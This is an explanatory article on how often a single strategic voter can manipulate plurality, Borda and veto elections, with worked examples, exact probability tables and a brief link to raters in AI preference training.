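# How often one strategic voter can manipulate Borda, plurality and veto, and whether the results apply to preference training

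## What are positional voting rules, and what counts as manipulation?

A positional voting rule picks one winner from ballots on which every voter ranks all the candidates. Each place on a ballot is worth a fixed number of points, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Under plurality, the best-known positional rule, a first place earns one point and every other place earns nothing. The other two rules that voting theorists study most are the Borda count and the veto rule, which also give points for lower places. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) describes similar point scales in Formula 1, where each race counts as a voter that ranks the drivers, and in the Eurovision Song Contest, where a first place is worth 12 points and a second place 10.

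With three or more candidates, a voter under plurality, Borda or veto can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking. Voting theorists call this manipulation, a technical term that doesn't imply wrongdoing. How often voters have this opportunity matters for elections, and possibly for AI. In preference training, developers train an AI model on people's judgments about which of its outputs are better. The people who supply those judgments, called raters, resemble voters because developers pool many raters' comparisons, and a rater who wants a particular result may have a reason to misreport.

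### Rankings, profiles and points

A ranking is a strict order of the candidates from best to worst. Three candidates a, b and c can be ranked in six ways: abc, acb, bac, bca, cab and cba, where abc means a first, b second and c last. A profile lists each voter's ranking, while a voting situation records only how many voters hold each ranking. With ten voters and three candidates, there are 6<sup>10</sup> profiles, about 60 million, but only 3,003 voting situations. Positional rules treat all voters alike, so the voting situation is enough to work out every candidate's score.

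A positional rule for m candidates is a list of m numbers, none larger than the one before it. A candidate gets the first number from each voter who ranks them first, the second number from each voter who ranks them second, and so on.

| Rule | Points with m candidates | Points with three candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality | 1, 0, ..., 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Borda | m−1, m−2, ..., 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
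| Veto (also called antiplurality) | 1, ..., 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

Adding the same amount to every number in the list, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, never changes the winner. With three candidates, positional rules therefore differ only in how much a second place is worth relative to a first: nothing under plurality, half as much under Borda, and the same amount under veto. A veto ballot is in effect a vote against one candidate, and the winner is the candidate the fewest voters put last.

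The choice of rule can decide the election. Suppose ten voters rank three candidates, a, b and c. Two voters rank them abc (a first, c last), three acb, four bca and one cba. Plurality elects a, who has the most first places, with five. Borda gives two points for each first place and one for each second place, so it elects b with 11 points, against 10 for a and 9 for c. Veto elects c, who has the fewest last places, with two.

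| Rule | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality | 5 | 4 | 1 | a |
| Borda | 10 | 11 | 9 | b |
| Veto | 5 | 7 | 8 | c |

Candidate a has the most first places but also the most last places. Only one voter puts c first, but only two put c last. Borda weighs both ends of the ballot, and b comes out just ahead. (With three candidates a Borda score is always the sum of the plurality and veto scores, since 2, 1, 0 is 1, 0, 0 plus 1, 1, 0.)

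### Manipulation by one voter

In single-voter manipulation, a voter changes their ballot from their true ranking, while all other ballots stay the same, and gets a winner they truly prefer to the original one. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can do this at any profile of true rankings.

The definition favors the manipulator by assuming that the other voters vote sincerely and do not react. It also assumes that the manipulator knows everybody else's ballot, which, as Grossi points out, is necessary to pick the right false one. That is unrealistic in most elections, though less so in a small committee or where opinion polls are good. Grossi also offers a more cautious reading, in which full information is a worst-case assumption, because nobody designing a vote can tell in advance how much a manipulator will know.

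Manipulation has been a concern since these rules were first proposed. Jean-Charles de Borda was an 18th-century French mathematician, naval engineer and member of the French Academy of Sciences. The Academy adopted his method for its membership elections in 1795, according to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA). Grossi writes that it later dropped the method because voters could manipulate it. Borda reportedly replied to this criticism, "My scheme is intended for only honest men." Grossi takes the remark from a 1958 book by Duncan Black. It may not have been aimed at the Marquis de Condorcet, who had attacked Borda's method in print, since the MAA knows of no recorded reply from Borda to him.

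### Ties

Candidates can tie, so "the old winner" and "the new winner" are defined only once there is a rule for breaking ties. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give an example with three voters under plurality. One voter ranks a first, another ranks b first, and the third has the true ranking cba. If all three vote sincerely, each candidate gets one point. If ties are broken alphabetically, a wins, which is the worst result for the third voter. That voter can manipulate the election by voting for b, who then wins.

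If a random draw breaks ties instead, sincere voting gives each candidate a one-in-three chance, while the false ballot makes b the certain winner. The cba voter avoids the risk of a winning but gives up the chance of c winning. Whether that is a gain depends on how much the voter likes b compared with a and c, which the ranking doesn't show. If c, b and a are worth 3, 2 and 0 to the voter, the false ballot is better because b is worth 2 and the draw is worth 5/3 on average. If b is worth only 1, the draw is better because its average falls only to 4/3.

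Pritchard and Wilson, in *Exact results on manipulability of positional voting rules*, handle this with stochastic dominance. A voter prefers one set of winning chances to another only if, for every k, the chance that one of the voter's k favourite candidates wins is at least as high, and for some k it is higher. With three candidates, this means that the favourite's chance must not fall, the least-liked candidate's chance must not rise, and at least one of the two must change. By this test the cba voter has no manipulation, because c's chance falls from one third to zero. A voter does manipulate the rule by turning an outright win for the least-liked candidate into an even draw between that candidate and a better one, or by turning a draw between two candidates into an outright win for the preferred one.

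Breaking ties by a fixed order is simpler to run than a random draw, and Pritchard and Wilson mention the French practice of electing the oldest tied candidate. But a fixed order favours some candidates from the start, while a random draw treats them all alike. Unless noted otherwise, the frequencies below assume random tie-breaking, with outcomes compared by stochastic dominance. The tie-breaking rule matters a good deal in elections with a handful of voters, because ties are common there.

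### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Could a cleverer rule avoid manipulation altogether? The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved, independently, that it could not, except at a price few would pay. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, limited the result to voting in which chance plays no role. Take any rule that

- uses ranked ballots, and lets voters hold any ranking whatever;
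- always selects exactly one winner, without any element of chance;
- has at least three candidates who can win under some profile.

Then either the rule is dictatorial, meaning that one fixed voter always gets their favourite among the candidates who can win, or some voter can manipulate it at some profile.

Dropping any of the conditions can make a strategyproof rule possible. With only two candidates, majority voting is strategyproof, since a false ballot can only help the candidate the voter likes less. Rankings can also be restricted so that the candidates lie along a line and every voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favourite on either side. Electing the median voter's favourite is then strategyproof if the number of voters is odd. With three candidates, unrestricted rankings, at least two voters and a fixed order for breaking ties, plurality, Borda and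 veto all let every candidate win and have no dictator, so each has at least one manipulable profile.

The original theorem does not cover random tie-breaking. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) covers most such cases. It proves that any strategyproof rule that uses ranked ballots to set each candidate's chance of winning must be a lottery over two kinds of rule: those in which only one voter's ballot has any effect, and those in which only two fixed candidates can ever win. One example is drawing a ballot at random and electing its first choice. Another is plurality with two voters and a coin toss for ties, because each candidate then has the same chance of winning as if one of the two ballots were drawn at random.

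Gibbard's test for manipulation in this setting is looser than stochastic dominance. A false ballot counts as manipulation if it raises the voter's expected utility on at least one utility scale that fits the voter's true ranking. By this test, the cba voter in the three-voter example does manipulate under a random draw, because the false ballot raises expected utility when c, b and a are worth 3, 2 and 0. A manipulation frequency computed with one test therefore does not apply to the other.

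The theorem shows that a manipulable profile exists, but not how common such profiles are. A rule fails to be strategyproof whether a voter could manipulate it at only one of the 60 million profiles for ten voters or at half of them. Distinguishing between such rules requires counting the manipulable profiles and making some assumption about which profiles are likely.

### How often: two models and one measure

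Most of the literature uses one of two assumptions. Under impartial culture (IC), each voter independently draws a ranking, with all possible rankings equally likely, so every profile is equally likely. Under impartial anonymous culture (IAC), every voting situation is equally likely. With two voters and three candidates, there are 36 profiles but 21 voting situations, so the two assumptions give different weights to the same elections.

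| Kind of voting situation | How many | Profiles in each | Chance of each under IC | Chance of each under IAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both voters hold the same ranking | 6 | 1 | 1/36 | 1/21 |
| The voters hold different rankings | 15 | 2 | 2/36 | 1/21 |

If two voters have different rankings, either voter could hold either one, so IC counts the situation twice, while IAC counts it once. The two voters therefore have the same ranking with probability 1/6 under IC and 2/7 under IAC. In larger electorates, independent draws tend to even out, so IC puts most of its weight on close contests, while IAC gives comfortable wins much more weight than IC does.

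The usual measure of how often one voter can manipulate is the manipulable share, which is the probability, under a stated model, that at least one voter can manipulate alone. It is also called the Nitzan-Kelly index, after Shmuel Nitzan and Jerry Kelly, who both studied such frequencies by random sampling. Pritchard and Wilson computed it exactly by going through the voting situations one by one.

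In their two-voter figures, the share for Borda is 1/6 under IC and 1/7 under IAC, and the share for veto is 1/3 under IC and 3/7 under IAC. Switching from IC to IAC lowers the share for Borda but raises it for veto, because the two models weight situations differently (see the table of weights). Under both rules, one voter can manipulate when the two voters disagree about first place but agree about last. With abc and bac, for example, a and b tie, and either voter can break the tie by ranking the rival last. There are three such situations, and IC gives them more weight. Under veto, a voter can also manipulate when the two agree completely. Two abc voters produce a tie between a and b, and either can break it in a's favor by ranking b last. This adds all six situations in which the voters agree, and IAC gives those more weight.

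The manipulable share differs from the chance that some coalition can manipulate, where a coalition is any group of voters who coordinate their false ballots. A coalition may have only one member, so this chance is never smaller than the manipulable share and is often much larger. For Borda with ten voters under IC, Pritchard and Wilson put the manipulable share at 32% and the chance that some coalition can manipulate at 60%.

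In the other direction, the share overstates how often any particular voter can manipulate. In plurality with four voters under IC, manipulation is possible only when the first choices split two, one and one, and at least one of the two voters who did not put the leader first ranks the leader last. That voter can then force a tie by voting for their second choice. The split has probability 4/9, and given the split, at least one of those two voters ranks the leader last with probability 3/4. The manipulable share is therefore 1/3, as Pritchard and Wilson also report. Given the split, a voter picked in advance has a 1/2 chance of being one of those two and, if so, a 1/2 chance of ranking the leader last, so that voter can manipulate with probability only 1/9.

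## How does one voter change the result?

One ballot moves each candidate's score by only a few points, so a single voter can change the result only when the contest is close. The voting rule determines how close it must be and which kind of false ballot works.

### Compromising and burying

Suppose a wins when everybody votes sincerely, and one voter would rather have b. That voter can try to raise b's score or to lower a's. Green-Armytage (2013), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, calls it compromising to rank b above b's true place, and burying to rank a below a's true place. (Both terms come from a now-defunct website by Blake Cretney.)

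One of Green-Armytage's examples allows both compromising and burying. In it, 49% of voters rank a right-of-centre candidate first, 48% a left-of-centre candidate and 3% a left-wing candidate. Under plurality, the right-of-centre candidate wins unless the left-wing candidate's supporters compromise by voting for the left-of-centre candidate, who then wins with 51%. Under Borda, the left-of-centre candidate wins if everyone votes sincerely, because nobody ranks that candidate last. The right-of-centre candidate's supporters can overturn this result by burying the left-of-centre candidate at the bottom of their ballots. Changing the result in this example takes a bloc of voters, but a single voter could use either strategy in a closer election.

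Under plurality, a voter who prefers b to a can only compromise, which means helping b by ranking it first. The sincere ballot does not rank a first, so a already gets no points from it, and ranking a lower cannot reduce its score. Under veto, the voter can only lower the score of a, by ranking it last. The sincere ballot ranks b above a, so b is not last and already gets one point, the most a veto ballot can give.

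Under Borda, every place in the ranking affects the score, so a voter can raise one candidate and lower another on the same ballot. With four candidates, a voter whose true ranking is cbad can report bcda. This raises b from two points to three and lowers a from one point to none.

These limits also determine who can manipulate in favour of b. Under plurality, only a voter whose favourite is a third candidate can do so, and under veto, only a voter who ranks a third candidate below a. A voter who truly ranks b first and a last already gives b the most possible help against a under every positional rule, and so has no reason to lie.

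### The best false ballot

A Borda voter with ten candidates has 3,628,800 possible rankings to choose from, but there is no need to try them all. Teplova and Ianovski (2022), in *Comparing the Manipulability of Approval Voting and Borda*, prove that one ballot is enough to settle whether a voter can manipulate. The voter can construct it as follows:

1. Add up the points that each candidate gets from all the other ballots.
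2. At the top, rank the candidates you truly prefer to the sincere winner, starting with the one who has the most points.
3. Below them, rank everyone else, including the sincere winner, in reverse order of points, so that the strongest comes last.

If any false ballot gets the voter a better winner, this one does. This holds for every positional rule, as long as a fixed order breaks ties. If two candidates are tied on points, the one this order favours counts as stronger.

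To see why it works, suppose some other false ballot would elect g, whom the voter prefers to the sincere winner. Let h be the candidate ranked first on the recommended ballot. The other voters give h at least as many points as they give g, and the recommended ballot gives h full points for first place, so h finishes with at least as many points as g would have had.

That leaves the candidates in step 3, one of whom might now overtake h. The recommended ballot keeps the highest score in this group as low as any ballot can, because it puts the strongest of them last, the second strongest next to last, and so on. For example, the third strongest is third from the bottom. To do better, another ballot would have to put all three of the strongest below that place, and there are only two places below it. The same reasoning applies to every other candidate in the group. Since g would have beaten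 all of them, if necessary on a tie-break, h does too.

The procedure finds a better winner for the voter whenever there is one, but not always the best one. It elects whichever of the preferred candidates has the most points from the other ballots, even if the voter's favourite could also win. To find the best possible winner, the voter can test one candidate at a time, starting with the favourite, by ranking that candidate first and the others from fewest points to most.

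*The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) introduced a procedure for testing whether a voter can make a single target win. It puts the target first on the ballot, then fills each lower place in order with any remaining candidate who can go there without overtaking the target. If no candidate can, it stops and reports that the target cannot win.

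If the search gets stuck, no ballot can elect the target. Suppose the search got stuck even though some ballot would elect the target. Among the candidates still unplaced, take the one that ballot ranks highest. That ballot ranks this candidate at least as high as the open place, and the target still wins. The candidate could therefore have taken the open place without beating the target, so the search would not have been stuck.

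The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem rules out complete protection against strategic voting, so Bartholdi and colleagues asked whether the difficulty of the calculation could protect elections. Under plurality and Borda, the calculation is too easy to do so. With ten candidates, their search for a successful false ballot takes at most 100 score checks. They also found that the same task is NP-complete under a rule that uses pairwise contests and a tie-break similar to those in chess tournaments. This means that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the number of candidates grows.

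The 1989 procedure counts a tie for first place as success. Obraztsova, Elkind and Hazon point out in *Ties Matter* that this amounts to breaking every tie in the manipulator's favour. The procedure can be adapted to any fixed tie-breaking order with a small change, which is to require the target to finish strictly ahead of any candidate who would beat it in a tie.

Breaking ties by random draw requires a different method, because how much the voter values each candidate then matters too. Obraztsova and colleagues start from the ballot that ranks all candidates from weakest to strongest, which makes the winning score as low as possible. The voter can then either raise one candidate above that score, so that it wins outright, or keep the winning score the same and add candidates to the tie as long as each one raises the average value of the draw. They prove that the better of these two options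 is the best the voter can do, and the calculation is still fast.

All these methods rely on the assumption that the voter knows the other ballots.

### How far one ballot can move the gap

Even the best false ballot may not shift the score gap between the sincere winner a and the voter's preferred candidate b far enough to make b win.

Write s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub>, ..., s<sub>m</sub> for the points that go with each place. If the voter truly has b in place i and a further down in place j, the sincere ballot already gives b an advantage of s<sub>i</sub> − s<sub>j</sub>. No ballot can give b a larger advantage than s<sub>1</sub> − s<sub>m</sub>, which comes from ranking b first and a last. The most that lying can add is therefore

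(s<sub>1</sub> − s<sub>m</sub>) − (s<sub>i</sub> − s<sub>j</sub>).

Under plurality and veto, first place earns one point more than last place, so one voter can shift the gap between two candidates by at most one point, however many candidates there are. Under Borda with m candidates, first place earns m−1 points more than last place. A voter who prefers b to a already gives b at least one point more than a when voting truthfully, so voting strategically can shift the gap by at most m−2 points. The voter reaches this limit by ranking b first and a last when b is directly above a in their true ranking. *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound in its analysis of Borda.

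A Borda ballot separates two candidates by one point, plus one more for each candidate ranked between them. A voter who wants b rather than a can widen the gap by moving all the other candidates between b and a. There are m−2 others, and any already there add nothing, so the voter can gain at most m−2 points this way. This limit is one point with three candidates, two with four, and eight with ten.

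With three candidates, one voter can shift the gap by at most one point under all three rules. Scores are whole numbers, so an outright winner leads by at least one point, and a lone voter can at most turn that lead into a tie. If a and b are already tied, the voter may be able to break the tie. No other change is possible, because turning an outright win for a into an outright win for b would take a shift of at least two points. So would replacing a tie between a and b with a tie between a and c, since c would have to go from behind b to ahead of b. Pritchard and Wilson show that a coalition can sometimes replace one tie with another in this way under Borda.

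A point is not worth the same under Borda and plurality, so a shift of eight points under Borda is not directly comparable to a shift of one point under plurality. Berker and colleagues instead compare rules by how many extra honest ballots, each identical to the voter's true ranking, would guarantee a result at least as good as the voter's best lie. They take the worst case over all elections and all fixed tie-breaking orders.

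Suppose a wins an election with m candidates, but one voter prefers b. Under Borda, m−2 extra honest copies of that voter's ballot can make up any shift the voter could produce by lying, because each copy brings b at least one point closer to a. Under plurality, it can take about half as many copies as there are voters. For example, suppose 50 voters put a first, 50 put b first, one voter has the ranking cba, and ties are broken in favour of a. The last voter can elect b by voting for b. Honest copies of that voter's ballot would all go to c, and it would take 50 of them for c to beat a.

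Under veto, one strategic vote may have an effect that no number of extra honest ballots can match. If everyone ranks the candidates abc, a and b tie. A single voter can break the tie by putting b last, but extra abc ballots leave it in place. Measured by the number of extra honest ballots needed to match one strategic vote, Borda gives a strategic voter less of an advantage than plurality does once the electorate is large compared with the number of candidates, even though the shift in points is bigger under Borda.

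### Which voters can do it with three candidates

Being able to shift the gap by a point is not enough if the same ballot lifts c into the lead. Pritchard and Wilson derive conditions that cover both requirements for any positional rule with three candidates. Let A, B and C be the sincere scores, with a ahead of b and c no higher than b. Let the rule give w<sub>1</sub>, w<sub>2</sub> and w<sub>3</sub> points for the three places. If x voters with the ranking bac and y voters with the ranking cba want to bring b level with a or past a, they need

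- A − B ≤ (w<sub>2</sub> − w<sub>3</sub>)x + (w<sub>1</sub> − w<sub>2</sub>)y
- A − 2B + C < 3(w<sub>1</sub> − w<sub>2</sub>)y

The upper inequality concerns whether one voter can close the gap between a and b. A bac voter can bury a by ranking it last, which lowers a's score by the difference between the points for second and third place. A cba voter can compromise by ranking b first, which raises b's score by the difference between the points for first and second place.

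The lower inequality keeps c from winning. Every ballot adds the same total number of points, so false ballots cannot change the average score of the three candidates. To finish at least level with a and strictly ahead of c, b must score above that average. Only the cba voters can raise b's score, since the bac voters already rank b first. Without a cba voter, b's sincere score must therefore already be above average.

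In general these conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because votes come in whole numbers. Under a rule that gives 4, 3 and 0 points, Pritchard and Wilson find an election in which three bac voters satisfy both inequalities and still cannot manipulate. For plurality, Borda and veto they prove that the problem does not arise. (Favardin, Lepelley and Serais (2002), in *Borda rule, Copeland method and strategic manipulation*, had already characterized the three-candidate elections in which one voter or a coalition can manipulate Borda.)

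For a single voter, one of x and y is 1 and the other is 0. The table shows which voter can force a tie when a leads b by one point, and which can break a tie between a and b when c is behind both.

| Rule | a leads b by one point, c is third | a and b tie, c is behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality | a cba voter | a voter with c first |
| Borda | a cba voter, or a bac voter if c is at least two points behind b | a voter with c first, or a voter with c last if c is at least two points behind |
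| Veto | a bac voter if c is at least two points behind b | a voter with c last if c is at least two points behind |

The two-point condition is the main obstacle to manipulation under veto. A voter who takes a point away from a has to give it to c, whom they like least, because b already has a point from this ballot. If a leads b by one point and c is one point behind b, burying a brings all three candidates level. The voter's second choice would have won, but now their last choice might win the draw. Pritchard and Wilson call this "inadvertent promotion of third candidates". It can also happen to bac voters under Borda, but not to cba voters, because their false ballot takes a point from c instead of adding one.

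The same obstacle arises when a and b are tied. If c is one point behind, a bac voter who ranks a last creates a tie between b and c, which that voter likes less than the original tie. But more voters have a chance to manipulate the result when a and b are tied, because those who prefer a can break the tie as well as those who prefer b. Under plurality, anyone whose favourite is c can settle the election by voting for their second choice.

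A voter may also want to manipulate in favour of c. If a is the outright winner, this can work only if c is exactly one point behind a. Since b is between them or level with c, b and c must then be tied for second place. A bca voter can bring c level with a under plurality or Borda by ranking c first. Under veto no voter can do this, because moving a to last place would also raise b's score. If a and b are tied for first place, no single voter can manipulate in favour of c.

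Under every positional rule, no voter can gain by breaking a tie between all three candidates. Only voters who rank a first would prefer a win for a to the three-way tie, and their ballots already put a as far above the average of b and c as the rule allows. Only voters who rank c last would prefer a tie between a and b, and they already give c the fewest points they can. Similar reasoning shows that no voter gains by creating a three-way tie.

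These conditions make it easy to check the ten-voter election in which plurality, Borda and veto each chose a different winner. Two voters ranked the candidates abc, three acb, four bca and one cba.

Under plurality, a leads b by 5 votes to 4, and the one cba voter can force a tie by voting for b instead of c. Under veto, c has 8 points, b has 7 and a has 5. Any of the four bca voters can force a tie between b and c by ranking c last instead of a. This moves one point from c to a, so b and c have 7 points each, and a, which was two points behind b, still trails with 6.

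Borda is the only one of the three rules that no single voter can manipulate in this example. The scores are 11 for b, 10 for a and 9 for c. Either of the two abc voters could try to help a by burying b (ranking it last), but this would give every candidate 10 points. A cab voter could have helped a by compromising (ranking a first), but no voter has that ranking.

### A fourth candidate

With four candidates, a Borda voter can shift the gap between two candidates by two points, which is enough to replace one outright winner with another. This can happen when one voter has the ranking bacd and two others have abcd.

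| Borda score | a | b | c | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the two abcd voters | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| With the sincere ballot bacd | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| With the false ballot bdca | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

If everyone votes sincerely, a beats b by 8 points to 7. The bacd voter prefers only b to a, so this voter's best false ballot puts b first. It then ranks the others from fewest to most points received from the abcd voters, which puts d (0) second, c (2) third and a (6) last. With this ballot, bdca, b wins by 7 to 6. Moving c and d above a lowers a's score by one point each, while b's score stays the same.

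Electing b honestly would have taken two extra voters with the ranking bacd, which matches the figure of m−2. One would only have tied a and b at 10 points each, while two would have given b a 13 to 12 win.

No single voter can manipulate plurality in this election. Candidate a beats b by two first places to one. The two abcd voters already have their favourite, and the only voter who wants a different winner already ranks b first and can't give b any more support.

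Under veto all three voters put d last, so a, b and c tie with three points each. With only three candidates, no voter could improve on a three-way tie, but here any of the voters can do so by putting c last instead of d. Then a and b still have three points, c has two and d has one, so the voter's two favourites each have a one in two chance of winning instead of one in three. As with three candidates, the change gives a point to the voter's least favourite, but here that candidate is d, who had no points and still can't win with one.

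## How often can one voter manipulate a small election?

In elections with three candidates and 4 to 12 voters, the chance that at least one voter can manipulate alone ranges from about 16% to 46%, depending on the rule, the number of voters and the model of preferences. Pritchard and Wilson calculated these chances exactly for plurality, Borda and veto by using a computer to examine every possible voting situation, which is feasible with so few voters.

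### Counting every election

Twelve voters ranking three candidates can produce about 2.2 billion profiles, which group into only 6,188 voting situations. With 150 voters, the largest electorate in Pritchard and Wilson's tables, there are about 699 million voting situations and a 117-digit number of profiles.

Symmetry between the candidates reduces the work almost sixfold. When a random draw breaks ties, renaming the candidates never affects whether somebody can manipulate, so Pritchard and Wilson look only at situations in which a has at least as many points as b, and b at least as many as c. They count each situation once for every way to assign its three scores to the candidates, which means six times if all the scores differ, three times if exactly two are equal, and once if all are equal.

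Reyhani, Pritchard and Wilson, in *A New Measure of Manipulability of Voting Rules*, apply this to two voters under Borda. Among the situations where a scores at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c, a single voter can manipulate only the situation with one abc voter and one bac voter. Because a and b tie there, relabeling the candidates gives three distinct situations out of 21, a share of 1/7 under IAC.

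For each situation, Pritchard and Wilson's program finds the smallest coalition that can manipulate. If two candidates tie for first place, a single voter is enough whenever manipulation is possible. If a leads b, each strategic voter can close the gap by at most one point under plurality, Borda and veto, so a coalition favouring b needs at least as many members as a's lead in points. Under other rules, the program has to try different mixes of voters. For example, if a rule gives 10, 9 and 0 points, a bac voter can close the gap by nine points and a cba voter by only one, but each bac voter who does so also gives c nine more points.

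The manipulable share is the total probability of the situations in which the smallest coalition that can manipulate the result is a single voter. The same calculation works for larger coalitions. With 12 voters under IC, one voter can manipulate Borda in 31% of elections, a coalition of at most two voters in 46%, and a coalition of some size in 64%.

### The exact shares for three candidates

| Voters | Plurality, IC | Borda, IC | Veto, IC | Plurality, IAC | Borda, IAC | Veto, IAC |
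| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.111 | 0 | 0.321 | 0.214 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.292 | 0.296 | 0.214 | 0.190 | 0.405 |
| 5 | 0.370 | 0.324 | 0.375 | 0.214 | 0.310 | 0.452 |
| 6 | 0.247 | 0.331 | 0.175 | 0.156 | 0.234 | 0.305 |
| 7 | 0.462 | 0.336 | 0.348 | 0.242 | 0.250 | 0.394 |
| 8 | 0.384 | 0.335 | 0.374 | 0.205 | 0.224 | 0.396 |
| 9 | 0.384 | 0.330 | 0.205 | 0.195 | 0.225 | 0.300 |
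| 10 | 0.434 | 0.325 | 0.354 | 0.210 | 0.197 | 0.350 |
| 11 | 0.419 | 0.317 | 0.363 | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.343 |
| 12 | 0.399 | 0.310 | 0.218 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.276 |
| 150 | 0.168 | 0.101 | 0.141 | 0.029 | 0.020 | 0.042 |

With three voters, plurality is the only one of the three rules that no single voter can manipulate. If each candidate has one first-place vote, nobody gains by breaking the three-way tie. If two voters share a favourite, the third already votes for the runner-up and cannot change the winner.

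Under IC, the share of elections that one voter can manipulate changes little for Borda between 5 and 12 voters, but more than doubles for veto between 6 and 8. Under IAC, plurality and Borda have the same share as each other with 11 voters and also with 12 (1,116 of the 6,188 situations). This looks like a coincidence, since the two rules differ with 10 voters and with 150.

In the table, plurality and Borda have lower shares under IAC than under IC in every electorate of four or more voters. Veto has a higher share under IAC with up to nine voters, and again with 12. *Manipulability of Aggregation Procedures in Impartial Anonymous Culture* (Aleskerov, Ivanov and colleagues, 2015) sampled a million elections for each size of electorate. It found lower shares under IAC for plurality and two elimination rules, clearly so from about 30 voters on. It left open whether other rules behave the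 same way, and the table shows that veto does not in small electorates.

### Checking the figures by hand

The smallest entries can be worked out by hand. In a veto election with three voters, for example, each voter puts one candidate last. If all three put c last, a and b tie with three points each. Any one voter can make their favorite of the two win by putting the other last, since c gets only one point, too few to win.

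No other pattern of last places lets a voter manipulate the result. If two voters put c last and one puts b last, a wins with three points, against two for b and one for c. A bac voter who puts a last instead of c only produces a three-way tie. If the three voters put three different candidates last, the result is already a three-way tie, and nobody gains by breaking it. The manipulable share is therefore the chance that the second and third voters both put the same candidate last as the first, which is 1/3 times 1/3, or 1/9.

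The same elections are more likely under IAC. Any of the three candidates can be ranked last by every voter, and the voters can then divide between the two remaining rankings in four ways. That gives 12 of the 56 voting situations, a probability of 0.214.

For plurality with four voters, the earlier calculation gave 4/9 times 3/4, or 1/3, under IC. Under IAC, manipulation is possible in situations where first places split two, one and one and at least one of the two lone voters ranks the leader last. There are three possible leaders, and the leader's two supporters can rank the other candidates in three ways. Three of the four combinations of rankings for the lone voters allow manipulation, so the total is 27 of 126 situations, which is again 0.214.

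With three voters under Borda, manipulation is possible only if exactly two of them have the same ranking. Suppose it is abc, which gives a four points, b two and c none. If the third voter has the ranking bac, bca or cba, one of the three can manipulate. If it is acb or cab, a finishes at least three points ahead. There are six rankings for the pair to share and three suitable rankings for the third voter, so one voter can manipulate in 18 of the 56 situations. Each of these can arise from three profiles, since any of the voters can be the odd one out, which gives 54 of 216 profiles, or 1/4. (Three identical rankings put the winner three points ahead, and with three different rankings nobody who wants another result can bring it about.)

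The calculation is manageable even for plurality with 12 voters, because a single voter can manipulate at only three splits of the first-place votes. The table shows it for IC.

| First places | Who can manipulate | Chance of this split | Chance that such a voter exists | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5, 5, 2 | Either supporter of the third candidate | 9.4% | 1 | 9.4% |
| 5, 4, 3 | A supporter of the third candidate who ranks the leader last | 31.3% | 7/8 | 27.4% |
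| 6, 5, 1 | The third candidate's supporter, if they rank the leader last | 6.3% | 1/2 | 3.1% |

The contributions add up to 39.9%, as in Pritchard and Wilson's table. Two splits contribute nothing, 4, 4, 4 because it is a three-way tie and 6, 6, 0 because there is no supporter of a third candidate to decide it. Most of the total comes from the 5, 4, 3 split, where the two models also differ most. It accounts for 31% of profiles but only 12% of voting situations, so the share under IAC is much lower, at 18.0%.

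### Why veto's share goes up and down in threes

Suppose instead that 12 voters under veto split their last places 3, 4 and 5 among a, b and c. Candidate a leads b by one point, and b leads c by one point, so a voter who ranked a last instead of c would create a three-way tie. This split adds nothing to veto's share, although it adds more than any other split to plurality's.

Under veto, one voter can manipulate only when a and b tie and c is at least two points behind them, or when a leads b by one point and c is at least two points behind b. The number of voters determines which distances are possible, because the last places must add up to that number. The possible distances always go up in steps of three.

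| Remainder when the number of voters is divided by 3 | c's distance behind two tied leaders | c's distance behind b when a leads by one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0, 3, 6, ... | 1, 4, 7, ... |
| 1 | 1, 4, 7, ... | 2, 5, 8, ... |
| 2 | 2, 5, 8, ... | 0, 3, 6, ... |

Distances of 0 and 1 are useless to a manipulator. When the number of voters is divisible by three, the shortest distance in both columns is useless, and such close three-way contests are common under IC. With 12 voters, last places split 4, 4, 4 or 3, 4, 5 in 38% of profiles, and nobody can manipulate in any of them. The only close split that prevents manipulation is 3, 4, 4 with 11 voters (20% of profiles) and 3, 3, 4 with 10 voters (21%). This is why veto's share under IC drops from 0.363 with 11 voters to 0.218 with 12. The bottom row of the main table also shows veto at a low point of its cycle, because 150 is divisible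 by three.

Ivanov (2023), in *Manipulability of Aggregation Procedures for the Case of Large Numbers of Voters*, took random samples for every electorate size from 3 to 100 voters and found the same three-voter cycle for both plurality and veto, but no visible cycle for Borda. The cycle is weaker in plurality because electorates divisible by three lose only the even three-way split. Each Borda ballot gives out three points in total, so when two candidates tie for first, the third is always a multiple of three points behind (unless all three tie), whatever the number of voters.

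The same reasoning gives an exact formula for veto under IAC when the number of voters n is divisible by three. Suppose a and b tie with L last places each. The L voters who put a last can divide between two rankings in L + 1 ways, and so can the L voters who put b last. The other n − 2L voters, who put c last, can divide in n − 2L + 1 ways. Multiplying these three numbers gives the number of situations for each L, and any of the three candidates can be the one left behind. Elections with a one-point lead can be counted in the same way, leaving out those without a voter who prefers the runner-up and puts the third candidate last. Adding everything up and dividing by the number of voting situations gives

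manipulable share = 20n(3n² + 8n − 15) / [9(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 5)].

This equals 0.214 for 3 voters, 0.276 for 12 and 0.042 for 150, which matches Pritchard and Wilson's counts. They listed published formulas for the single-voter share of plurality and Borda under IAC, but did not know of one for veto.

### Formulas, full counts and samples

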